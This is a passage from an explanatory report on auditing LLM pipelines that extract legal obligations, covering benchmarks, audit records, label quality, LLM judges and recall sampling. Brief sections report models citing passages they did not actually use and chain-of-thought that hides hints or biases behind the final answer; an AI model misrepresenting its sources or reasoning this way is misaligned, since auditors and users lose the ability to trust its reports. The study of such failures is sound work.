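| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
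| Mixtral 8x22B | 16 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 20 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 20 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The published averages exclude unusable outputs, which favors the models that failed most often. GPT-4o has the highest published value score, but it drops to third if its three failures count as zero. Scoring failures as zero is harsh, since a working pipeline would normally retry. *From Judgments to Issues*, for example, reruns the extraction on a judgment until the output has valid syntax and fits the schema.

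GPT-4o was better at finding regulations than at filling in their fields. Across five prompts, its F1 for finding regulations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, while its field scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.74. The field scores exclude regulations that the model missed. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o found 83% of the regulations and scored 0.71 on their fields, so its field score would be about 0.59 if missed regulations counted as zero.

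The six models did particularly poorly on reference numbers, with value scores of 0.40 to 0.60. This was partly because the experts always recorded whichever reference came first in a document, a rule they didn't give the models. One document, for example, carries both "Substitute Senate Bill No. 292" and "Public Act No. 24-59". Errors with dates were more serious. The models often missed the unlabelled date at the top of a document and took a later one with a label such as "Approved on:", regardless of what had been approved.

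A company can avoid some of these errors by copying the reference and date from the official register when it downloads the document, rather than relying on a model to extract them. This matters because an auditor needs both to find the right version of the law.

The scores probably understate how well models perform in late 2026, because all six models date from 2024 or 2025 and the strict matching counts "rug" and "rugs" as different products. Twenty documents is also a small sample. The results are more useful for showing which fields are difficult to extract than for predicting how a current model would perform.

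### Correct values with the wrong passage

Extracting the regulations separately from the document details left GPT-4o's value score at 0.71 but lowered its passage score from 0.65 to 0.61. Circi and colleagues suggest that the model may have formatted its quotations badly or been "lucky" and reached the right value from the wrong passage, but the averages aren't enough to tell which.

Suppose Condition 4.2 sets a deadline of 28 days for outfall W1 and Condition 4.3 sets a deadline of 28 days for outfall W2. The pipeline records the right deadline for W1 but cites Condition 4.3. An auditor who looks only for "28 days" in the cited passage will approve the record. If the regulator later shortens the W1 deadline to 14 days, software that tracks changes to the cited passage will detect no change in Condition 4.3 and leave the old deadline in the calendar.

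An auditor should therefore count a record as verified only if the value and its source passage are both correct. Separate averages for values and passages aren't enough to calculate the share of records that meet this standard. If 71% of values and 61% of passages were correct, the share with both correct could be anywhere from 32% to 61%.

A model can also take a value from its training data and attach a citation afterwards. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by replacing a fact in the source passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that used the passages would give the false fact. Six small models from 2024 gave the original fact in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. For the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory included a citation.

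If a statute has changed since a model was trained, the model could give the old deadline from memory and cite the amended section. Entailment checkers did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory in the experiment, but simply checking whether the cited passage contained the stated value would have worked. For Qwen2.5-7B, the passage contained the value in none of the 35 answers from memory and in 96.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages.

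Software should therefore look for each number or date in its cited passage. This check doesn't work directly on calculated values, such as the 28 April deadline in a calendar, so the pipeline should extract "28 days" first and let ordinary code calculate the date. The check also can't detect when the model answers from memory and happens to match the source.

### What an audit record should contain

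An audit trail must let someone establish what happened without asking the people who built the pipeline. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital tool that drafts visit notes. When follow-up care is delayed for several patients, investigators need to know which version was running, which prompts and settings it used, who approved its wider use and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits. In many organisations that information is spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

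An adequate record of an extraction contains at least the items below. The law already requires some of them for drug records. In this invented example, the model gave the wrong deadline for Condition 4.2 and a reviewer corrected it.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Document | File hash, version of 3 March 2026 and a stored copy |
| Parsed text | The text the model received, and the parser's version |
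| Passage | Condition 4.2, characters 18,204 to 18,433 |
| Model | Provider, exact version and any identifier for the provider's system configuration |
| Prompt | Full text, including definitions and retrieved passages |
| Settings | Temperature 0, random seed 7, maximum output length |
| Raw output | "Deadline: 30 days" |
| Checks | Quotation found; "30" not in the passage, so flagged |
| Reviewer | Staff ID |
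| Edit | 30 days changed to 28, with the reason |
| Time | A timestamp for the model call, each check and the edit |

The log should also make tampering evident. A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly store a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person can't alter it.

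The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores only hashes of its prompts and responses by default, to limit the data it keeps. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is authentic, but no one can recover a lost prompt from it. Hospitals have good reasons to limit copies of patient data, so they can keep the full text in a restricted store and put only the hashes in the general log.

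### Why a second run can differ

An auditor can't count on reconstructing a result by running the same prompt again, because hosted models don't reliably give the same output twice. Setting the temperature to 0 turns off random sampling, so the model always picks the most probable word, but other sources of variation remain.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as a frequent cause of differences in output at temperature 0. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which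 one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. The type and number of processors can also shift the probabilities, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Providers also change their systems. According to *Advanced usage* in OpenAI's developer documentation, outputs are only "(mostly) deterministic" when a customer fixes the random seed and all other settings. OpenAI provides a system fingerprint that signals changes on its side, so the audit record should include it.

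How much the answers vary between runs depends on the model and task. Lin and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three datasets 50 times at temperature 0, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2 Flash. On average, 93% to 99% of the runs gave the most common answer word for word, and 97% to 99.8% gave one with the same meaning. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports much larger differences between models on financial tasks. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were perfectly consistent over 16 runs per task, but GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent.

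One model of 120 billion parameters is limited evidence for Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that small models suit regulated work better, especially since the way a provider runs a model also affects consistency. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B by making the calculations independent of batch size, which reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A company that runs its own model could accept slower output, but most customers of hosted models can't make the change themselves.

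The stored raw output is therefore the evidence of what the model produced. A different deadline on a rerun doesn't show that someone altered the original record, but it is a reason to reread the passage.

### The model's own explanation

Some pipelines also store the model's stated reasoning, but that text is not a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers planted hints in questions, and GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers, by a rough keyword count. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justify answers to ordinary questions without disclosing the biases that influenced those answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. Even so, an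 auditor should use the explanation only to find passages worth reading, and verify the extracted value against the source.

### Missed items have no passage to check

Provenance helps verify what the pipeline extracted, but it provides no evidence about what the pipeline missed. Empty fields are hard to verify for the same reason. For example, no single quotation can prove that a duty has no exceptions, because an exception could appear elsewhere in the permit.

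Asking a model whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested eight LLM judge designs on them. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%).

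Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. The corresponding figures for another version were 24.6% and 2.7%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, so neither can replace people reading the source.

Stored passage positions can at least make that reading easier. Software can use them to highlight every sentence in a permit that no record cites, and a reviewer can check those sentences for missed duties. The reviewer should still read the cited sentences, because one sentence can contain two duties and the pipeline may have extracted only one.

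## Testing against legislation labelled by experts

The people who write the reference labels for a legal text make several choices, each of which can change the pipeline's score.

### How people make reference labels

A team usually writes guidelines, has at least two people label the same text separately, measures their agreement and then settles the disagreements. Schwarz and Strötgen (2026), in *ANNOTARES*, did this for 539 sentences from three German statutes. Six annotators marked which words state a legal condition and which state its consequence. The lead author and at least one other person labelled each sentence. On the data protection act, which supplied most of the sentences, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89.

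Annotators could flag sentences they were unsure about, and the team removed the seven that anyone had flagged. This makes the test slightly easier, because it leaves out the sentences that people found hardest.

The lead author then settled the disagreements. In 84.4% of cases the labels matched or differed only trivially, for instance over a punctuation mark. The lead author chose their own version in 12.7% of cases and the other annotator's in 2.9%, and so favoured their own reading in about four out of five real disputes. A neutral third person might have decided some of these differently, and every changed label could alter a model's score.

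The figure of 0.89 also depends on counting word by word. If two people put the boundary between condition and consequence three words apart in a 40-word sentence, they still agree on 37 words. Scoring that requires exact boundaries would count both the condition and the consequence as mismatches.

Labellers can agree closely without being experts. *RegDivergence-101* (2026), which compares life-science rules across jurisdictions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a solution architect and a product manager, neither of whom had formal regulatory credentials. Agreement was lower among the three legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), who scored each excerpt on how well an AI system complied with the EU AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651, which the paper calls too low for strong conclusions. They gave one excerpt about credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5. Judging compliance is harder than finding duties,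 which may explain part of the gap.

Agreement also varies between fields of the same record. The three compliance experts who labelled data for *ComplianceNLP* reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a sentence obliges, permits or forbids, but 0.78 on what a cross-reference points to. A model's score on cross-references is therefore less certain than an equal score on the type of rule.

### How EURO-5K got its labels

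Legal experts at the EU's Joint Research Centre had already marked 30,432 passages in 136 EU acts as reporting requirements. When Koniaris and colleagues examined these for EURO-5K, published in June 2026, they found that some were form labels or headings and that about 35% ran over several sentences. Others were duties of conduct or publication. The team kept a sentence as a reporting obligation only if it met five criteria, shown here with invented sentences that fail them:

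| Criterion | Sentence that fails |
|---|---|
| The main verb is a reporting action | The operator shall use the official form when notifying the regulator. |
| The language is mandatory | The operator may notify the regulator of planned repairs. |
| The recipient is a regulatory or oversight authority | The regulator shall inform the operator of its decision. |
| The duty is to submit information for oversight | The operator shall submit its payment claim to the regulator. |
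| The sentence mainly states the duty, not the report's contents | The quarterly report shall include the discharge temperature. |

These criteria suit the EU's effort to measure reporting burdens, but a company might need others. For example, the instructions exclude a duty to submit a monitoring plan because it is preparatory paperwork. A factory operator who must submit such a plan by a fixed date would still want the deadline in the compliance calendar.

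Software removed obvious errors and split the long passages, and then Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, applied the five criteria to each sentence. To check the results, two people separately labelled a sample of 200 sentences. They agreed on 80.3% (kappa 0.613). The automated labels matched one person's on 81.8% (kappa 0.636) and the other's on 90.0% (kappa 0.804), and contradicted both people in eight cases.

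The automated labels therefore agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. The published percentages imply that when the two people disagreed, the automated label matched one particular person's label about seven times out of ten.

In three further rounds, Koniaris and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the existing labels and used it to search for missed obligations among the sentences labelled negative. Claude and human reviewers then checked what it found. The team discarded this BERT model before the final tests, but it had already affected the labels. If the original experts and BERT both missed an obligation, it could stay in the dataset as a negative, and a later model's correct detection of it would be counted as a false positive.

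The finished dataset has 5,253 sentences, of which 1,751 are reporting obligations and 3,502 are negatives. The negatives include 532 hard negatives, which use the language of obligation without meeting the criteria. Without them, a model could score well just by detecting "shall" and "submit".

### What an F1 of 0.89 means

The test set has 788 sentences, with 263 obligations, from acts that the models had not seen in training.

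| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 90.9% | 22.8% | 0.365 |
| Grammar rules | 71.0% | 74.5% | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with five examples | 64.2% | 93.5% | 0.762 |
| Legal-BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 91.6% | 0.891 |

Fine-tuning mostly reduced false alarms, since Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt alone already found more obligations than any other method in the table. It was the only model the team tested this way, and it dates from 2024, so the results don't show how well a large model from late 2026 would do.

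The model matches the final labels better than the two annotators matched each other. Its F1 is 0.89, while the annotators' kappa was 0.613, and the published figures imply an F1 of about 0.80 when one annotator's labels are scored against the other's. The model can score higher because the final labels come from one procedure, applied in the same way to thousands of sentences, and a fine-tuned model can learn its patterns. The score measures how well the model reproduces EURO-5K's rules. A company's own lawyer would probably agree with the model less often than the final labels do.

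Errors in the labels also limit how much a score near 0.9 can tell us. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong in each class, so that 13 of the 263 "obligations" are not obligations and 26 of the 525 negatives are. A perfect extractor would return 276 sentences and get credit for 250:

- Precision = 250 / 276 = 90.6%
- Recall = 250 / 263 = 95.1%
- F1 = 92.8%

A model that had learned the same mistakes could score higher than the perfect one. The difference between 0.883 and 0.891 therefore means very little, and the team's own tests found it was not statistically significant.

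### One obligation in three sentences

A third of the sentences in EURO-5K are reporting obligations, a much higher share than in real legislation. Even if all 30,432 original marks had been correct and each had covered one sentence, reporting obligations would make up only 16% of the 187,829 sentences in the source acts.

Precision falls when obligations are rarer. The fine-tuned Llama model wrongly flagged 37 of the 525 negatives, or 7%. If its error rates stayed the same in 10,000 sentences containing 100 reporting obligations, it would find about 92 of them and raise about 700 false alarms, so precision would fall from 87% to 12%. If 16% of the sentences were obligations, precision would be about 71%.

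Those estimates are probably too pessimistic, because ordinary sentences are easier to reject than hard negatives. Koniaris and colleagues ran their models on 1,451 sentences from a separate sample of EU legislation. At a 7% false-alarm rate, the Llama model would have raised about 100 false alarms, but it flagged only 87 sentences. The team checked 25 of those and judged 23 to be real reporting obligations. Across all seven fine-tuned models, 145 of 175 checked sentences (83%) were real obligations. This is better evidence of precision in practice than the main test, though it comes from people checking the models' own output. The sample can't be used to measure recall for reporting obligations, because its labels mark only regulatory statements in general.

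The team tested recall on unfamiliar text using 257 reporting obligations from financial rules, which someone else had labelled. The paper's summary gives recall of 88.7% to 90.3%, but those are the scores of the two best of the seven models. The fine-tuned Llama model that came first on the main test had the lowest recall, 67.7%, missing 83 of the 257 obligations.

Precision on this set is meaningless because the set has no negatives, so a model that flagged every sentence would get a perfect score. The recall figures may be slightly too low, because most of the 29 obligations that one BERT model missed were of kinds that EURO-5K deliberately excludes, such as public reports by the European Commission.

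### Grading a model's own answers

In *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues at the University of Bologna (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, to extract duties from the EU AI Act. A search for words such as "shall" and "must" first produced 729 candidate sentences. The model classified 603 as obligations and 31 as prohibitions. Most of the others create an institution or a legal status, as in "The Board shall be composed of one representative per Member State".

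Five legal experts (four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher) graded the model's answers on 60 randomly chosen sentences. Each sentence had three reviewers, and the third settled disagreements.

| Task | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the sentence states an obligation | 93% |
| Type of obligation, party and required action | Over 99% each |
| Conditions | 97% |
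| Standard, time or method required | 94% |
| Thing the duty concerns | 89% |

The paper's summary calls the 93% "precision", but the main text calls it accuracy and explains that neither precision nor recall can be calculated from answers marked only right or wrong. "Over 99%" means the reviewers found no errors, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be several per cent.

Galli and colleagues did not measure recall, and a duty phrased without one of the keywords never reached the model. They made random checks and compared some provisions with the French and German versions. They report no substantial omissions but give no count. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) also lacks a measure of recall. Its precision of 95.5% for duties in US environmental rules comes from checking 66 extracted items, which leaves out any duties the extraction missed.

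Alpha, which measures agreement among the experts, was 0.29 for the 93% result and slightly negative for the party and the action. The paper interprets the negative values as systematic disagreement, but a simpler explanation is that chance agreement is very high when reviewers mark few answers as wrong. For example, if two reviewers each mark a different one of 60 answers as wrong, they agree on the other 58, yet kappa is −0.02. The negative values are therefore no reason to doubt the results for party and action. The 0.29 is a greater concern because it suggests that the reviewers often disagreed about which classifications were wrong.

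### Comparing a model with an expert list

For *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements*, Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg first had legal experts list 108 software requirements for two rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Of these, 61 concern people's right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and 47 concern their right to move their data to another service. The experts drew on the law itself, official guidelines, court rulings and academic work. They settled differences in joint sessions and did not calculate their level of agreement, so it is unknown how much another group's list would differ.

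GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then generated requirements with the help of retrieval, and a legal expert graded them.

| | Right of access | Right to portability |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements generated | 22 | 14 |
| Correct | 14 | 5 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 7 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 2 |
| Published accuracy | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Fully correct only | 63.6% | 35.7% |
| Expert requirements covered | 16 of 61 (26%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |

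The published accuracy counts partly correct items as successes. An item could be partly correct because it left out part of the legal rule, and in a compliance calendar the missing part could be the exception or the deadline. The generated lists also contained 12 duplicates.

The last row is the study's recall, which is very low, partly because many of the experts' requirements came from guidelines and rulings, while GPT-4o's came almost entirely from the GDPR. But the model covered only 16 of the 33 access requirements that the experts took from the GDPR itself. The retrieval step gave it only four short passages from each source at a time. A current model that read each document in full might do much better, so the study is better evidence about this pipeline design than about what models can do now.

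### Rejected answers change the test

A pipeline applies its own rules for which answers count before anyone scores it. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, measured the effect of such rules using annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Four open models from 2026 extracted economy-wide events that had affected each company, such as Covid-19, from the reports' risk sections. Gun stored the models' answers and changed only the rules for accepting them.

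The original rule rejected everything a model returned for a section if any part failed a check. For example, four of the 32 risk quotations that a model returned for the chipmaker Skyworks didn't match the source, so the rule also discarded a correctly quoted event. Under this rule, only 77.6% of 12,398 sections had accepted answers from all four models. When Gun checked and accepted each type of answer separately, the share rose to 98.6%.

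The rejected sections were not a random sample. Excluding near-empty sections, 40.2% of the sections that the new rule recovered came from before 2010, compared with 21.2% of those that had passed the original rule. The recovered sections were also longer. A team that tests a permit pipeline only on documents that passed every check would likewise risk measuring accuracy on the easier ones. Recording a rejected answer as "no obligation found" would be worse, because it would report a software failure as a finding about the law.

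Definitions can matter even more. When Gun included two more sections of each annual report and counted a catch-all category, the share of reports with a recorded event rose from 33.7% to 89.4%. Both figures are based on the same stored answers from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

### LLM judges in place of experts

Many teams use another model to grade the extractions. Gun had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models from 2026, judge whether 700 extracted events were valid. They gave the same verdict on 86% of the events, with a kappa of 0.69. Two runs of Claude agreed on 95% to 97%, so running one judge twice would have made the verdicts look more reliable than they are. Both judges rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted an error, so they can catch clear mistakes. No human coder checked their verdicts on the real records.

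Gun did compare both models with two human readers on another task. Software had replaced 100 inexact quotations with text from the source, and the readers and models judged whether each replacement kept the meaning. The two readers agreed with each other on 83 replacements, and the two models agreed with each other on 86. But in six of those 86 cases, both readers chose a different answer from the models. A team that sent only the models' 14 disagreements to a person would have missed all six.

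Other comparisons with experts give mixed results. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an LLM judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found a kappa of only 0.452 on the predicted outcome. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the examining committee and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee identified. The result may also depend on which experts serve as the reference. A review of medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

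The four LLM judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026) ranked models on legal tasks in almost the same order, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. This agreement supports using the judges to choose between models, but it doesn't show that the best model is accurate enough, because the judges could rank the models correctly while overrating them all.

### How four models can miss the same clause

In a companion study, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) examined why models agree on wrong answers. The same four models looked for debt covenants with a numerical threshold, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. These covenants are contractual obligations, so the task is close to legal extraction.

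Write a model's yes-or-no answer as

Z = Y ⊕ c ⊕ e

Here Y is the right answer, c is an error that all the models share, e is an error specific to one model, and ⊕ means that an error of 1 flips the answer. Comparing two models gives

Z₁ ⊕ Z₂ = e₁ ⊕ e₂

Models agree when they make the same error, just as they do when they are all correct, so their rate of disagreement gives no information about the errors they share.

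To find the shared errors, Gun had two separate LLM readers, from Anthropic and OpenAI, go through 420 filings in full. In 220 of these, all four models had found no threshold, but the readers found one in 16. Every one of the 16 misses came from a rule that the four models shared:

| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The passage filter left the clause out | 5 |
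| The threshold was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The clause ran across a page break, so the quotation check failed | 1 |

In the last case, all four models had correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1. Their quotations left out the page number in the middle of the sentence, and the software deleted all four records.

Gun estimates that the four models together missed about one in eight filings that state a threshold, so none of them could have recall above about 88%. Adding a fifth model to the same pipeline would not fix this. Someone has to read a sample of the documents where every model found nothing, in the original files rather than the passages the pipeline selected.

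Models can share errors of judgement too. Gun gave twelve other models a broader question about covenants in 500 documents and compared their answers with those of an LLM reader. For a typical pair, both models differed from the reader 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a sample of 11 documents where all twelve models agreed with each other but not with the reader, Gun found that the reader was wrong in seven, the models were wrong in two, and two were unclear. Correcting the reader's seven errors barely changed the ratio.

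The one-in-eight estimate has a similar weakness because it relies on LLM readers, with Gun settling their disagreements. When Gun separately labelled 30 clauses that had a settled answer, 24 of the labels matched that answer. The individual causes are more certain than the overall rate because anyone can verify them in the filings.

### Which legal results rest on independent labels

| Result | Source of the right answers | Recall |
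|---|---|---|
| Koniaris and colleagues: F1 of 0.89 on EURO-5K | Legal experts' marks, revised with Claude Sonnet 4 and human checks | Measured, on a selected sample |
| Koniaris and colleagues: outside financial rules | Labels made separately from EURO-5K | 67.7% to 90.3% |
| Abualhaija and colleagues: GDPR requirements | A list that legal experts wrote without the model | 26% and 17% |
| Galli and colleagues: 93% and over 99% on the AI Act | Experts grading the model's answers | Not measured |
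| Gun: debt covenants | LLM readers, with some human checks | At most about 88% |
| De Jure: above 4.70 out of 5 | An LLM judge | Not measured |

The GDPR requirements and the financial rules have the most independent labels and the lowest recall. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute this to the labels alone, but the highest scores in the table come from grading a model's own output, which can't reveal duties the model missed.

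Tests against independent labels support the claim that small fine-tuned models can find most sentences that state one kind of duty. They give much less support to the claim that models can extract complete records, with the right conditions, exceptions and deadlines. The telecommunications test by Horner and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and its best models, from 2024 and 2025, got only about 70% of the rules fully right.

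## How large a sample a reliability claim needs

A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy may have checked 20 records or 2,000, and a mediocre pipeline could easily get 19 out of 20 right by luck. The vendor should therefore also report how many records it checked, how it chose them and a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that lawyers who rely on a single estimate may accept a set of documents as thorough when it is seriously incomplete.

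### The interval around a percentage

The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near 100%. If x of n checked items are correct and p̂ = x / n, its limits are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If many teams repeated the test with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

*Who Gets Heeded?*, the study of US environmental rules, counted 63 of 66 extracted obligations as correct, or 95.5%:

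- Middle of the interval = (0.9545 + 0.0291) / 1.0582 = 92.95%
- Half-width = 1.96 × √(0.000657 + 0.000220) / 1.0582 = 5.49 percentage points
- Interval = 87.5% to 98.4%

The true precision could therefore be below 90%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an upper limit of 100.5%, which is impossible.

The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows:

| Correct | Percentage | 95% Wilson interval |
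|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

These limits account only for chance in choosing the sample, not for mistakes in the reference labels or for a sample of unusually easy documents.

### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose a team checks n records and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of that happening is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence, the team needs that chance to be at most 5%:

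(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 clean checks. For 1% it gives 298.1, so the team needs 299. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the error rate and gives 60 and 300.

A rule that allows no errors also rejects many good pipelines. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 checks without a mistake. A larger sample that tolerates an error or two gives the same protection against a bad pipeline and is fairer to a good one:

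| Errors allowed | Checks needed to support an error rate below 5% | Chance that a pipeline with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 59 checks but extends the sample to 93 when it finds one error, a pipeline with a 5% error rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

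### Why recall is harder to establish

Every item checked in the pipeline's output counts towards the precision estimate. Missed obligations are much harder to sample because they are scattered among thousands of sentences that contain no obligations.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points can take 385 relevant documents. Lawyers often treat that figure as the total number of documents to sample. If only 2% of the collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 19,250 documents to include 385 relevant ones. The figure of 385 assumes the worst case, a recall near 50%. If recall is about 95%, roughly 73 relevant documents give a similar margin, but finding them in the same collection would still mean sampling about 3,650 documents.

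Lawyers face this problem in discovery before trial, when they search for the documents the other side has requested, which they call "responsive". For more than a decade, they have used software to sort large collections, a practice known as technology-assisted review (TAR). To estimate how much the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it discarded. This is an elusion test, and elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are responsive.

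The same test works for obligations. Suppose a set of permits contains 10,000 sentences. The pipeline flags 1,000, and a reviewer confirms that 900 of them state obligations. The team then reads a random sample of 600 of the 9,000 unflagged sentences and finds three obligations.

- Elusion = 3 / 600 = 0.5%
- Estimated missed obligations = 0.5% × 9,000 = 45
- Estimated recall = 900 / (900 + 45) = 95.2%

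Three is a small number, so the estimate is uncertain. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 600 is 0.17% to 1.46%, so the pipeline could have missed from 15 to 131 obligations. If it missed 131, recall is 900 / 1,031, or about 87%.

Even if the 600 sentences contained no obligations, the team could say with 95% confidence only that recall was at least about 95%. To claim 99%, the team would have to check nearly 3,000 sentences and find no obligations in them. That number would be somewhat lower after correcting for sampling such a large share of the pile.

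A review can have low elusion (the share of discarded documents that are responsive) and still miss many responsive documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 responsive ones. Ten of 1,500 sampled discarded documents are responsive, an elusion of 0.67%. Because the discarded pile is so large, that rate implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact, though it was also estimated from a sample.

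Readers' mistakes matter more when obligations are rare. If a reader wrongly marks one ordinary sentence in 200 as an obligation, they would report three "missed obligations" in 600 sentences even if the pipeline had missed none. A second person should check every apparent miss. Readers can also overlook real obligations, so it helps to have two people read at least part of the sample.

### Misses outside the discarded pile

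An elusion test covers only what the software discarded. It can't detect responsive documents that the software found and a human reviewer then rejected. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, illustrates the difference with five million invented documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
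|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test alone would count all 250,000 accepted documents as correct and only the 80,000 in the unreviewed pile as missed, for a recall of 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. In Forrest's example, reviewers are wrong about 40% of the documents they reject, which is extreme, but he also cites five real comparisons from a 2024 study by O'Halloran and colleagues, in which elusion tests put recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than samples of every pile did.

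A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap. An older kind of TAR, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions, had 100% recall according to its elusion test, but 64% when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions. The elusion test found no responsive documents in the discarded pile, but contract reviewers had wrongly rejected some elsewhere in the collection.

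An extraction pipeline with human review has the same weak point. In the permit example, the reviewer dismissed 100 flagged sentences as false alarms. If 20 of those were real obligations, recall would be 93.3% rather than 95.2%, and sampling the unflagged sentences would not reveal the error.

A search or filter can also remove relevant documents before the software processes them. Forrest points out that if a keyword search keeps 50% of the responsive documents and TAR finds 70% of those, recall for the whole process is 35%. A passage filter in a permit pipeline can lower recall in the same way.

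### The recall levels that courts accept

US courts have set no general minimum for recall. The best-known figure comes from a 2018 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, on how the parties should search for documents. Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove it. A review with lower recall could still be adequate, and one with higher recall could be inadequate, depending on how many documents it missed and how much they matter. If the discarded or rejected documents still include many that are important and aren't duplicates, the party must continue its review and repeat the test as needed.

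The order also sets out a method for parties that use TAR. A lawyer who knows the case reads a mixed set of 500 accepted documents, 500 rejected ones and 2,000 that no one reviewed, without being told which group each came from or how it was coded. This matters because a reader who knows that every document in a sample was discarded may expect to find nothing.

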